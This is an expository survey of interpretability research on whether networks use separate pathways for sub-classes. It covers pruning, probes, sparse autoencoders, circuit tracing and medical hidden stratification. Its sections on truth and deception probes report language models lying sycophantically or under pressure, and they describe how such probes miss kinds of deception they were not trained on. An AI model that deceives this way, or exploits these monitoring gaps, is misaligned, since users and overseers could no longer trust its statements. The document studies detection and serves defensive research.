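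These results suggest that the network processes pictures of anglers with tench differently from pictures of tench seen from the side. But the gates depend on everything in the image that influences the prediction, so they would vary between the two groups even if most of the route were shared. The ablation does not show how much of the route is shared, because Wang and colleagues report only its effect on overall accuracy. They could have switched off the channels that are critical only for pictures with anglers and checked whether the network still recognised tench seen from the side.

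### A path that works may not be the path in use

Finding a pathway by removing everything that seems unnecessary has a deeper problem. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that removing one neuron can switch on another that was off in the original network. The remaining neurons may then reach the right answer by a route that the original network never used.

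Suppose, for example, that two neurons, p and q, both have the value 1 for some image. The next layer has neurons u = ReLU(p) and v = ReLU(q − 2p), and the output is u + v.

| Neurons removed | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p and u | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q and v | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, the signal goes through p and u, and v is off. A search for the smallest path that preserves the output could just as well return q and v. Ablation can also mislead. Removing p doesn't change the output, even though the signal normally goes through p, because v switches on and replaces u. Only removing u alone reveals the original route. So if a researcher switches off rose neurons and sees no damage, the network may still normally use them.

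Khakzar and colleagues measured how often pruning selects neurons that were off in the original network, using a VGG-16, 1,000 ImageNet images and paths that kept 10% of the neurons. With a pruning algorithm they designed to produce bad paths, about 69% of the selected neurons had been off. With the method of Wang and colleagues, the share was about 8% when all gates started at 1, as in the original work, and higher when they started at random values. The objection is therefore much more serious for pruning in general than for the paths that Wang and colleagues reported.

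Khakzar and colleagues instead select neurons by their contribution to the output. One of their two measures is the size of the activation times the gradient, much as in *PURE*. A neuron that is off contributes nothing by this measure, so it can't enter the path. In the example, p and u each contribute 1, and q and v contribute 0.

### Planting the sub-classes first

It is also hard to tell whether a method for finding pathways works, because nobody knows the true pathways in a trained network. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) tried to create a case where they knew what the method should find. They trained a small network to recognise the ten MNIST digits, then trained it further to tell whether a digit is odd or even. They trained a second network of the same design only on the odd-even task, starting from random weights. They expected the first network, but not the second, to identify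 the digit before classifying it as odd or even.

The method of Vu and colleagues looks for the critical neurons of each layer, the smallest set that contains all the information the layer has about the output. It then clusters the images of one class using only the activations of these neurons. They scored the clusters by the average uncertainty, in bits, about an image's digit once its cluster is known. For five equally common even digits, the score ranges from 0 for perfect clusters to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for clusters unrelated to the digit.

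For the network that had first learned the digits, the uncertainty was lowest with five clusters, which matches the number of even digits. The clusters in this network carried more information about the digit than those in the network trained only on odd and even. The results were similar but less distinct for a VGG network trained to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10. Linear probes confirmed the difference between the two digit networks. The probes distinguished odd from even about equally well in both, but their accuracy differed clearly when identifying the ten digits.

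The design provides a comparison that most searches for pathways lack, but it relies on the assumption that the first network still uses the digits after further training. The digit clusters might be left over from the earlier task, with the odd-or-even answer computed in some other way. The assumption about the second network is also doubtful, because Carbonnelle found neurons that separated digits with the same label in a network trained only on two merged classes. Vu and colleagues added noise to the critical neurons, which usually hurt accuracy more than adding noise to neurons chosen by other methods. This suggests that the critical neurons matter for the task as a whole, but it is still unknown whether some matter only for fours and others only for eights.

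Vu and colleagues also applied the method to Inception-v3, a network trained in the ordinary way. Among the images it classified as goldfish, one cluster showed a single fish and another a shoal. A neuron in a middle layer was active for one cluster but not the other, though it was not among the most active neurons for goldfish overall. For the class "bee", a different neuron distinguished close-ups from pictures dominated by flowers. Both cases are good candidates for the test missing here, because each divides a real class into recognisable modes and involves a specific neuron. If the goldfish neuron is part of a separate pathway, switching it off should harm recognition of one group much more than the other.

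### Circuits for whole classes

Recent work has applied such interventions systematically to classes, but not to the modes within them. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 output classes of AlexNet. They scored every weight by its estimated contribution to the class's output neuron, averaged over a few images of the class, and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero until the circuit could no longer replace the original neuron.

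To test a circuit, they replaced the full network's score for the class with the circuit's score. They measured how often the network recognised the class and subtracted its false alarms. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5% by this measure, compared with 52.3% for the intact network. The circuits' average sparsity was 45.3%, which by the usual definition means that a little under half of the weights were removed.

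Most pairs of classes had very similar circuits, though a few pairs shared little. Part of the overlap is due to the circuits' size, since if two circuits each kept a random 54.7% of the weights, about 38% of the weights in at least one of them would be in both. By contrast, *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the paths of different classes are almost exclusive. It looks at neurons in the higher layers, where specialisation for particular classes is more likely, whereas Andrade and Konkle compare weights throughout the network.

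The reduced networks in the 2018 work had 90% fewer neurons in those layers and recognised 98.6% of images of their own class. They also accepted 11.0% of images from other classes. With ten equally common classes, about half of the images they accepted would therefore belong to other classes. This suggests that neurons sufficient to recognise a class may not be sufficient to reject the others.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), an earlier abstract from the AlexNet project, reports much smaller circuits. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the intact network's score. The typical circuit peaked at 188% of that score, with 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that pathways in the full network inhibit one another, and that pruning removes this competition.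 But a circuit that performs so much better than the original is not computing the same thing, so the warning of Khakzar and colleagues applies to it too.

This evidence is causal because the circuits keep working after the other weights are removed. But the scores are averages over the whole class, so they don't show whether the network processes sub-classes separately. The circuit for "tench", for example, would combine any weights that matter only for side views with any that matter only for pictures with anglers.

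The procedure could easily be adapted by extracting one circuit from side views and another from pictures with anglers, then testing each circuit on both kinds of picture. If the pathways are separate, each circuit should do well on its own kind and badly on the other. Comparing two circuits extracted from random halves of the side views would show how much difference to expect by chance. Andrade and Konkle needed only four images per class for a stable ranking of the weights, so even a rare sub-class could provide enough images.

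## Sub-class features and concept directions in language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neurons that respond to both cars and dogs, so researchers usually look for concepts in directions instead of neurons. At each layer, the model has a vector of activations for every token, and a concept such as "this statement is true" may correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. Researchers define the concept by choosing which examples belong to it, rather than taking it from the training data. The concept's modes are different kinds of example, such as true statements about chemistry and true statements about the plot of a novel.

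### One direction for a concept

There are two common ways to find the direction. The difference of means subtracts the average activation vector of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it. The other method trains a linear probe and uses its weights as the direction. With either method, an example's score is the inner product of its activation vector with the direction.

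The table applies the difference of means to a concept with two equally common modes. All examples without the concept sit at the origin. The last column shows the result if the researcher knows only the first mode and computes the direction from it.

| Positions of the two modes | Difference of means | Scores: mode 1 / mode 2 / the rest | Score of mode 2 with the direction from mode 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
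| (3, 0) and (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 / 0 / 0 | −9 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 / 4.5 / 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 3) | (1, 1.5) | 3 / 3.5 / 0 | −3 |

In the first row, the modes cancel and leave no direction. A trained probe does not help, because the other examples lie between the modes and the convexity limit applies. In the second row, one direction detects both modes perfectly, as it did for the orthogonal roses and orchids, but it is impossible to tell from the scores that there are two.

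The second and third rows also show how a detector can fail on a new kind of example. The direction from mode 1 alone scores mode 2 the same as the rest, or lower, even though another direction works for both modes. A detector's failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that two modes have nothing in common.

### Regions instead of directions

The case in the first row is plausible. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The four classes can be linearly separable while the concept "stripes" is not, because tigers and zebras may sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two.

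Crabbé and van der Schaar propose describing a concept by a region, which may consist of several clusters. They define the concept density of a representation h as its average similarity to the examples with the concept minus its average similarity to those without. If the similarity of two points at distance r is exp(−r²/2), the density in the first row of the table is about 0.49 at both modes and −0.99 at the origin, so it detects the concept even though the difference of means is zero. In practice, they fit a support vector classifier, which gives a similar curved boundary but stores fewer examples.

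They compared regions with directions in image networks for handwritten digits and 200 bird species, and in a network for heartbeat recordings. The region classifiers were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in the last layers. For each class and concept, they also calculated the share of the class that falls in the concept's region. For birds, this share correlated at 0.86 with the share of the class that human annotators marked as showing the concept. The usual score based on directions correlated at 0.52.

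The second comparison favours regions by design, because the score based on directions measures how often a small step towards the concept raises the probability of the class, not how common the concept is. The first comparison is fairer, but Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that follow directly from the class. A flexible classifier could recognise the clusters for digits such as 6 and 8 and label them "loop" even if the network represents no loops, so the result shows only that the concept is decodable.

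### Kinds of truth

Truth is a good test for language models because a truth detector would be useful and true statements come in many kinds. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that difference-of-means probes transfer between some factual domains, as *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how far this transfer extends by training probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual types of lie.

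The first is sycophantic lying, in which the model answers a science question, then switches to a different option after reading that a supposed expert prefers it. The second is what the researchers call expectation-inverted lying. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as a lie.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own type. Probes for the five types of truth transferred well to one another, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual types of lie. The probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. The labels may be part of the reason. If true statements count as lies in the training data, a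 probe that responds to literal truth would learn the opposite sign.

A single probe trained on all types performed well on all of them. The failures therefore resemble the second and third rows of the table, where a common direction exists but one mode is not enough to find it. Ying and colleagues also isolated directions that detect one type of truth but perform close to chance on the others. They conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

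### Why "orthogonal" directions may still agree

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven sets of questions, from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly between sets. In t-SNE plots, the activations clustered more by task than by whether the answer was correct.

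Cosine similarity between probes can mislead because activations hardly vary in most directions. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they look like opposites. But on data with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second, their scores have a correlation of +0.98, because the second coordinate barely changes. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which gives the correlation between the probes' scores. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well their probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

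The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles do. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on that seventh task. A single probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than separate probes for each task. In both studies, then, one direction can cover many kinds of truth when they are included in training, but may miss a kind that was left out.

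Training can also change how far apart the kinds are. Probes for four types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base Llama model, but only 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

One experiment tested whether truth directions affect a model's answers by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model. It measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. On average, directions for single types raised this difference by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The single-type directions may therefore be closer to what the model uses. But a change of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer by only about 5%, and all the test questions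 were factual, which favours directions from factual data.

### Kinds of deception

Probes for deception show the same problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model received each factual statement both after a prompt asking it to be honest and after one asking it to be deceptive, and the probe learned to tell which kind of prompt preceded the statement. The researchers varied the prompts, facts, layer and choice of tokens across 2,000 probes. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the set of facts for only 2.5%.

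They then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten data sets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all data sets | 0.721 |
| Best kind-specific probe for each data set | 0.797 |

On one data set, where the model has an incentive to misstate a fact it has learned, the standard probe scored 0.374 and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. The scores in the last row of the table are optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each data set after seeing the results, and with more than twenty probes to choose from, some improvement would occur by luck. In further tests on synthetic data, probes matched to the kind of deception often beat the standard probe when that kind was known in advance.

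The information is present, since probes trained directly on a data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. Kumar (2026) describes a similar contrast in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, where probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but fail severely when the data change. The paper considers whether deception occupies one direction, several directions or a cone, or whether the probes merely track the model's uncertainty.

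Successful transfer needs to be interpreted as carefully as failure. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie detector that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, with only 12 facts in each. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template instead of the deception. Changing the subject is also a weak test of transfer if the kind of lie stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth probes trained on one task can fail when the layer, the instructions or the difficulty of the task changes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, so some earlier failures may have occurred because the models were not capable enough.

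### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only the distinctions that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the activation strength of feature i. The encoder, a single layer of ReLU neurons, computes fᵢ(x), so a feature is either off or adds a positive multiple of its direction to the sum.

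Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to Σᵢ fᵢ(x). The penalty keeps most features off for any one input, which allows training to learn more features than the layer has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Many of the features responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, even though no single neuron did.

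### Feature splitting

As the dictionary grows, several narrow features often replace one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a code that represents computer data as strings of letters and digits. The 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

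Two of the three features responded mainly to letters and digits within base64 strings. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing ordinary text. Nobody had labelled this distinction or expected the model to make it. Parts of different broad features can also merge in a larger dictionary, so splitting does not always produce a neat hierarchy.

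Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of narrow features, which the model packs close together, and that a small dictionary summarises them. If so, a larger dictionary comes closer to the model's own sub-classes. Alternatively, the model may use a few general features in combination, and the autoencoder may create the narrow ones because they reduce its penalty.

For example, suppose a model represents flowers in a text with four orthogonal directions of length 1, for "red", "white", "rose" and "orchid". It represents a red rose as the sum of the directions for "red" and "rose". Two dictionaries, each with four features, reconstruct every flower's representation exactly.

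| Dictionary | Features active for a red rose | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|
| Red, white, rose, orchid | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Red rose, white rose, red orchid, white orchid | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training pushes toward it, even if later layers use colour and kind separately. In that case, the feature "red rose" would describe a real cluster of activations, but the model would have no separate pathway for red roses.

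### Feature absorption

The same saving can make a general feature unreliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with four features. Feature 0 was active in 25% of the examples. Feature 1 was active in 5%, and only when feature 0 was active too, just as every rose is a flower.

The autoencoder learned one direction for feature 0 alone and another for the sum of features 0 and 1. When both features were present, only the second direction activated. The supposed detector for feature 0 therefore missed a fifth of the cases where that feature occurred, although the reconstruction was still perfect. Chanin and colleagues call this failure absorption because the specific feature takes over part of the general one. When the four features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. In ordinary splitting,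 the narrow features still have clear meanings and together cover the broad one. For example, separate features in one dictionary responded to words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L.

They found absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, by asking it for the first letter of words. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short", and a feature specific to that word activated instead. This feature's direction aligned only about a fifth as well with the linear probe for S as the general feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much to the "starts with S" signal.

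Switching off the feature for "short" strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if the probe's direction had first been removed from the feature. The model therefore seems to use the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other words, although the dictionary contains two separate features.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it became more common with larger dictionaries and stronger sparsity. A larger dictionary can therefore reveal finer distinctions but also create more false boundaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature dominates.

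### The model's sub-classes or the method's?

Two findings by Bricken and colleagues seem to support the view that narrow features belong to the model. They trained a second model from different random weights and gave it its own dictionary. The median correlation between best-matching features in the two models was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Narrow features also affect the output differently from one another. For example, the base64 feature for digits makes another digit less likely as the next token, which is correct given how the text is split into tokens.

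Neither finding rules out combinations. Two autoencoders with the same penalty would form the same combinations from similar models, and a sum of "base64" and "digit" would also have the effects of both. Chanin and colleagues describe some direct evidence for combinations. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

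Researchers could decide individual cases with a test like the one on "short", by removing the component that a narrow feature shares with its neighbours and checking whether that feature still has an effect of its own. If it has none, the boundary probably comes from the dictionary. If an effect remains, the model may treat the sub-class differently, but showing a separate pathway would still require the double dissociation described for image networks.

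### Separate cases in arithmetic

Circuit tracing, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable substitute and then maps how the substitute's learned features affect one another on a given prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute with 30 million features. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they tested its predictions by changing activations in the original.

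To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Both pathways run for the same sum, so they divide the task into parts, not sub-cases. The sub-cases are handled within the second pathway, where separate features respond to different pairs of final digits. For example, one feature responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9, in either order.

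This feature is also active outside ordinary arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. The model thus uses the same feature in many kinds of text but has separate features for different sums.

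The swap shows that these features influence the answer, but not that the model has a separate mechanism for every pair. It could, for instance, represent each digit as an angle, with 36 degrees per unit. The digits 6 and 9 would then give 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, equivalent to 180 degrees, the angle for 5. A sparse dictionary might divide this uniform calculation into separate cases, and swapping two of them would still change the answer correctly. A stronger test would use 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, which have the same sum. If the mechanisms are separate, suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 should damage only the first calculation, and suppressing the feature for 7 and 8 only the second.

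### Shared routes across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the model uses one set of features to identify the language and another to work out the opposite, and that the three languages largely share the second set. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts.

They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. This is causal evidence that the three languages share a route through the model, although the replacement features had to be set to six times their normal activation. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

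On translated paragraphs, features also overlapped most in the middle layers and least near the input and output. The languages therefore merge only in part. They have to separate again because the model must output a different word in each language, whereas a flower classifier outputs the same label for every mode of a class.

These examples are a selective sample, so they show that particular routes exist but not how often models divide a task into cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism.

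### Why cases can be useful anyway

Dividing inputs into cases can help researchers study a model even if the model does not compute with those cases. Programmers often test software by grouping inputs that a program should treat alike and checking a few from each group. If experiments confirm that a language model treats all texts about red roses alike, and differently from texts about white orchids, a researcher can study a handful of groups instead of every possible text. This works whether the model has a feature for "red rose" or combines "red" with "rose".

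A dictionary of combinations can describe a model well on familiar text and still give wrong predictions on other inputs. It needs a new feature for each yellow flower, and its existing features do not predict how the model will treat one it lacks, such as a yellow orchid. A dictionary of property features can describe the yellow orchid once it has a feature for "yellow".

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and to use matching probes, which is a form of case analysis. This should work best when the list of kinds is nearly complete. Even probes for all five truth types that Ying and colleagues studied would have missed most sycophantic lies.

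## Hidden sub-classes in medical and other applied classifiers

A lie detector that misses one kind of lie can still have a good average score if that kind is rare in the test data. Medical classifiers have the same problem. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, near the centre of the lung or near its edge, and a network may recognise some of these much better than others. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

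One example is a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. It finds 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of those that a radiologist described as subtle. Subtle fractures make up 6% of the total, so missing a tenth of them lowers the overall rate by just 0.6 percentage points.

A classifier can perform poorly even on a common sub-class. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease accounts for 43% of the abnormal cases. A network trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.76 for this disease and 0.91 overall. The labels may partly explain the lower score, because they mark only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

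### The chest drains

The most serious case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for images without one. (If all three values used the same negative images, the first would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed.)

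If a patient has a chest drain, a doctor has already diagnosed and treated the collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a program that only detects drains has no diagnostic value. Patients without a drain need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Yet a pure drain detector would score well on this test set, where 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain. If no patients without pneumothorax had drains, it would find those 80% without false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.90, higher than the real network's 0.87. On patients without drains, it would score only 0.5. The real network scored 0.77 on these patients, so it had learned to detect more than drains, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not erase drains from the images to measure how much its predictions depended on them.

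A radiologist looking through the network's errors was the first to notice that many of the missed cases had no drain. Clustering came later, although Nguyen and Kornblith retell the case as one in which it revealed the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means to check whether clustering could separate the images with drains from those without. They clustered the last-layer representations of the pneumothorax images into two to five groups and looked for two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster.

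This is only a partial success, since 84% is barely above the 80% in the whole class. If the two clusters covered the whole class, the high-error cluster would hold about 6% of all the images and only a quarter of the images without drains. The same procedure failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where images with metal hardware made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

### Clustering, then retraining

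In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use clusters to improve the network as well as to examine it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the network may perform poorly on a rare sub-class even when a solution exists that works for all sub-classes. The table restates one of their examples in terms of flowers and trees, where a positive score means "flower".

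| Sub-class | Position | Score x₁ + x₂ | Score −x₁ + 4x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses (common) | (4, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Orchids (rare) | (−4, 2) | −2 | 12 |
| Oaks (common) | (−4, −4) | −8 | −12 |
| Pines (rare) | (4, −2) | 2 | −12 |

As orchids and pines become rarer, a linear classifier with weights of limited size approaches a multiple of the first score, which misclassifies both. Training for the worst sub-class leads to the second score, which classifies all four correctly.

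Training for the worst sub-class normally requires sub-class labels. Sohoni and colleagues replace these with clusters in a method they call GEORGE:

1. Train a network on the class labels in the usual way.
2. Take the last-layer representations of the training images and reduce them to one or two dimensions.
3. Cluster each class separately. Choose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, and in two dimensions also split off smaller clusters where this improves the score, because rare sub-classes otherwise disappear into large clusters.
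4. Train a new network to minimise the average loss of whichever cluster has the highest, that is, the maximum over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over the n_c images in cluster c.
5. From this second training run, keep the version of the network that does best on its worst cluster of validation images.

They tested GEORGE on four data sets with known sub-classes. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are male. A version of MNIST groups the digits into "below 5" and "5 or above" and leaves out most of the eights. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and 48% of the benign ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin.

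| Data set | Measure for the worst or hardest sub-class | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | Accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| MNIST with few eights | Accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| ISIC, benign lesions without a patch | AUROC | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| ISIC, benign lesions that needed a biopsy | AUROC | 0.875 | 0.876 |

Sohoni and colleagues' headline gain of up to 22 percentage points comes from the Waterbirds dataset, with a validation set in which the rare sub-classes were more common than in training. When the validation set has the same sub-class proportions as the training set, the gain is 13 points.

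On ISIC, the clusters separated lesions with and without patches almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, the clustering also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Retraining brought no real improvement, even with the true sub-class labels, and Sohoni and colleagues suspect that the lesions in this group are simply harder to classify. Finding the group is still useful, because doctors who saw only the overall AUROC of 0.957 would trust the network too much on such lesions.

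GEORGE's clusters were poor on CelebA. Retraining with the true sub-class labels reached 89.3%, compared with 53.7% for GEORGE, which did poorly even against baselines that applied the same retraining to whole classes or random groups. Clustering the representations of BiT, a network pretrained on a huge image collection, raised the result to 87.3%. But BiT gave worse results on the other three data sets, and choosing by silhouette score would not have led a user to it for CelebA. The user would have needed some sub-class labels to know which representation to trust.

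### Clusters of mistakes

Sohoni and colleagues explain why it should be possible to find a sub-class with low accuracy. If two sub-classes had the same distribution of last-layer representations, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that their representations are at least partly separated. For example, if two equally common sub-classes have accuracies of 90% and 60%, 80% of the misclassified images belong to the second sub-class, so the errors alone form a rough cluster.

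For the same reason, such a cluster is weak evidence of separate processing. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where GEORGE gained most, it clustered a single number per image, the representation's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially means picking the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. The cluster that best matched "waterbirds on land" contained about 90% of those images, but they made up only about a fifth of the cluster, so it does not show that the network had learned a distinct mode. Yang and colleagues' experiments with aeroplanes and dogs are better evidence for modes, because the sub-classes separated without any gap in accuracy.

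Clustering a network's last layer can't reveal sub-classes that the network has fully blended. The network is equally accurate on these sub-classes, so clustering doesn't miss a failure confined to one of them, but they may still differ in ways that matter to a doctor. For example, a network might detect two kinds of tumour equally often even though one is far more urgent. Partly blended sub-classes are a greater practical problem because their accuracies can differ while most of their images overlap in the last layer. Similar sub-classes tend to overlap in this way, and their clusters often change from one training run to the next. Separation also depends on the network's architecture. On the MNIST task, a small convolutional network separated the hidden digits clearly, while a fully connected one did so much less.

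### Separate features without separate routes

A network can misclassify a waterbird on land even though it has recognised the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

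As a simple repair, they then kept all the layers of an ordinarily trained network except the last, and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The method also works for text, as in CivilComments, which concerns toxic online comments, and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words give a misleading hint.

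| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The lower layers must therefore have contained the useful features already. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird adds 1 and a landbird subtracts 1, while water adds 1.5 and land subtracts 1.5. A waterbird then scores 2.5 on water and −0.5 on land, so the network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The four combinations of bird and background form four clusters, but the network processes the bird separately from the background and in the same way in all four, with no separate route for "waterbirds on land". A new last layer helps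 by giving the background less weight.

The repair's linear classifier could not reliably recover the useful feature when the misleading one predicted the label perfectly and was much easier to learn. The method also needs examples sorted by group, so someone must already have discovered the sub-classes.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer re-training on the ISIC skin lesion images. No malignant lesion in the data has a coloured patch, so they pasted patches onto some images of malignant lesions to create that group.

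| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new last layer detects many more malignant lesions, but it also labels more benign lesions malignant. For lesions without a patch, the mean of the benign and malignant accuracies rises only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so most of the apparent gain comes from labelling more lesions malignant. The original network did no worse on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without, so patches do not explain why it missed so many.

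Le and colleagues looked at where individual last-layer neurons respond in an image. Some respond only to patches and some only to lesions, but others respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. A new last layer can give a patch neuron no weight, but it can't separate a mixed neuron's response to patches from its response to lesions. The evidence is activation maps for selected images, and Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

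### Searching without sub-class labels

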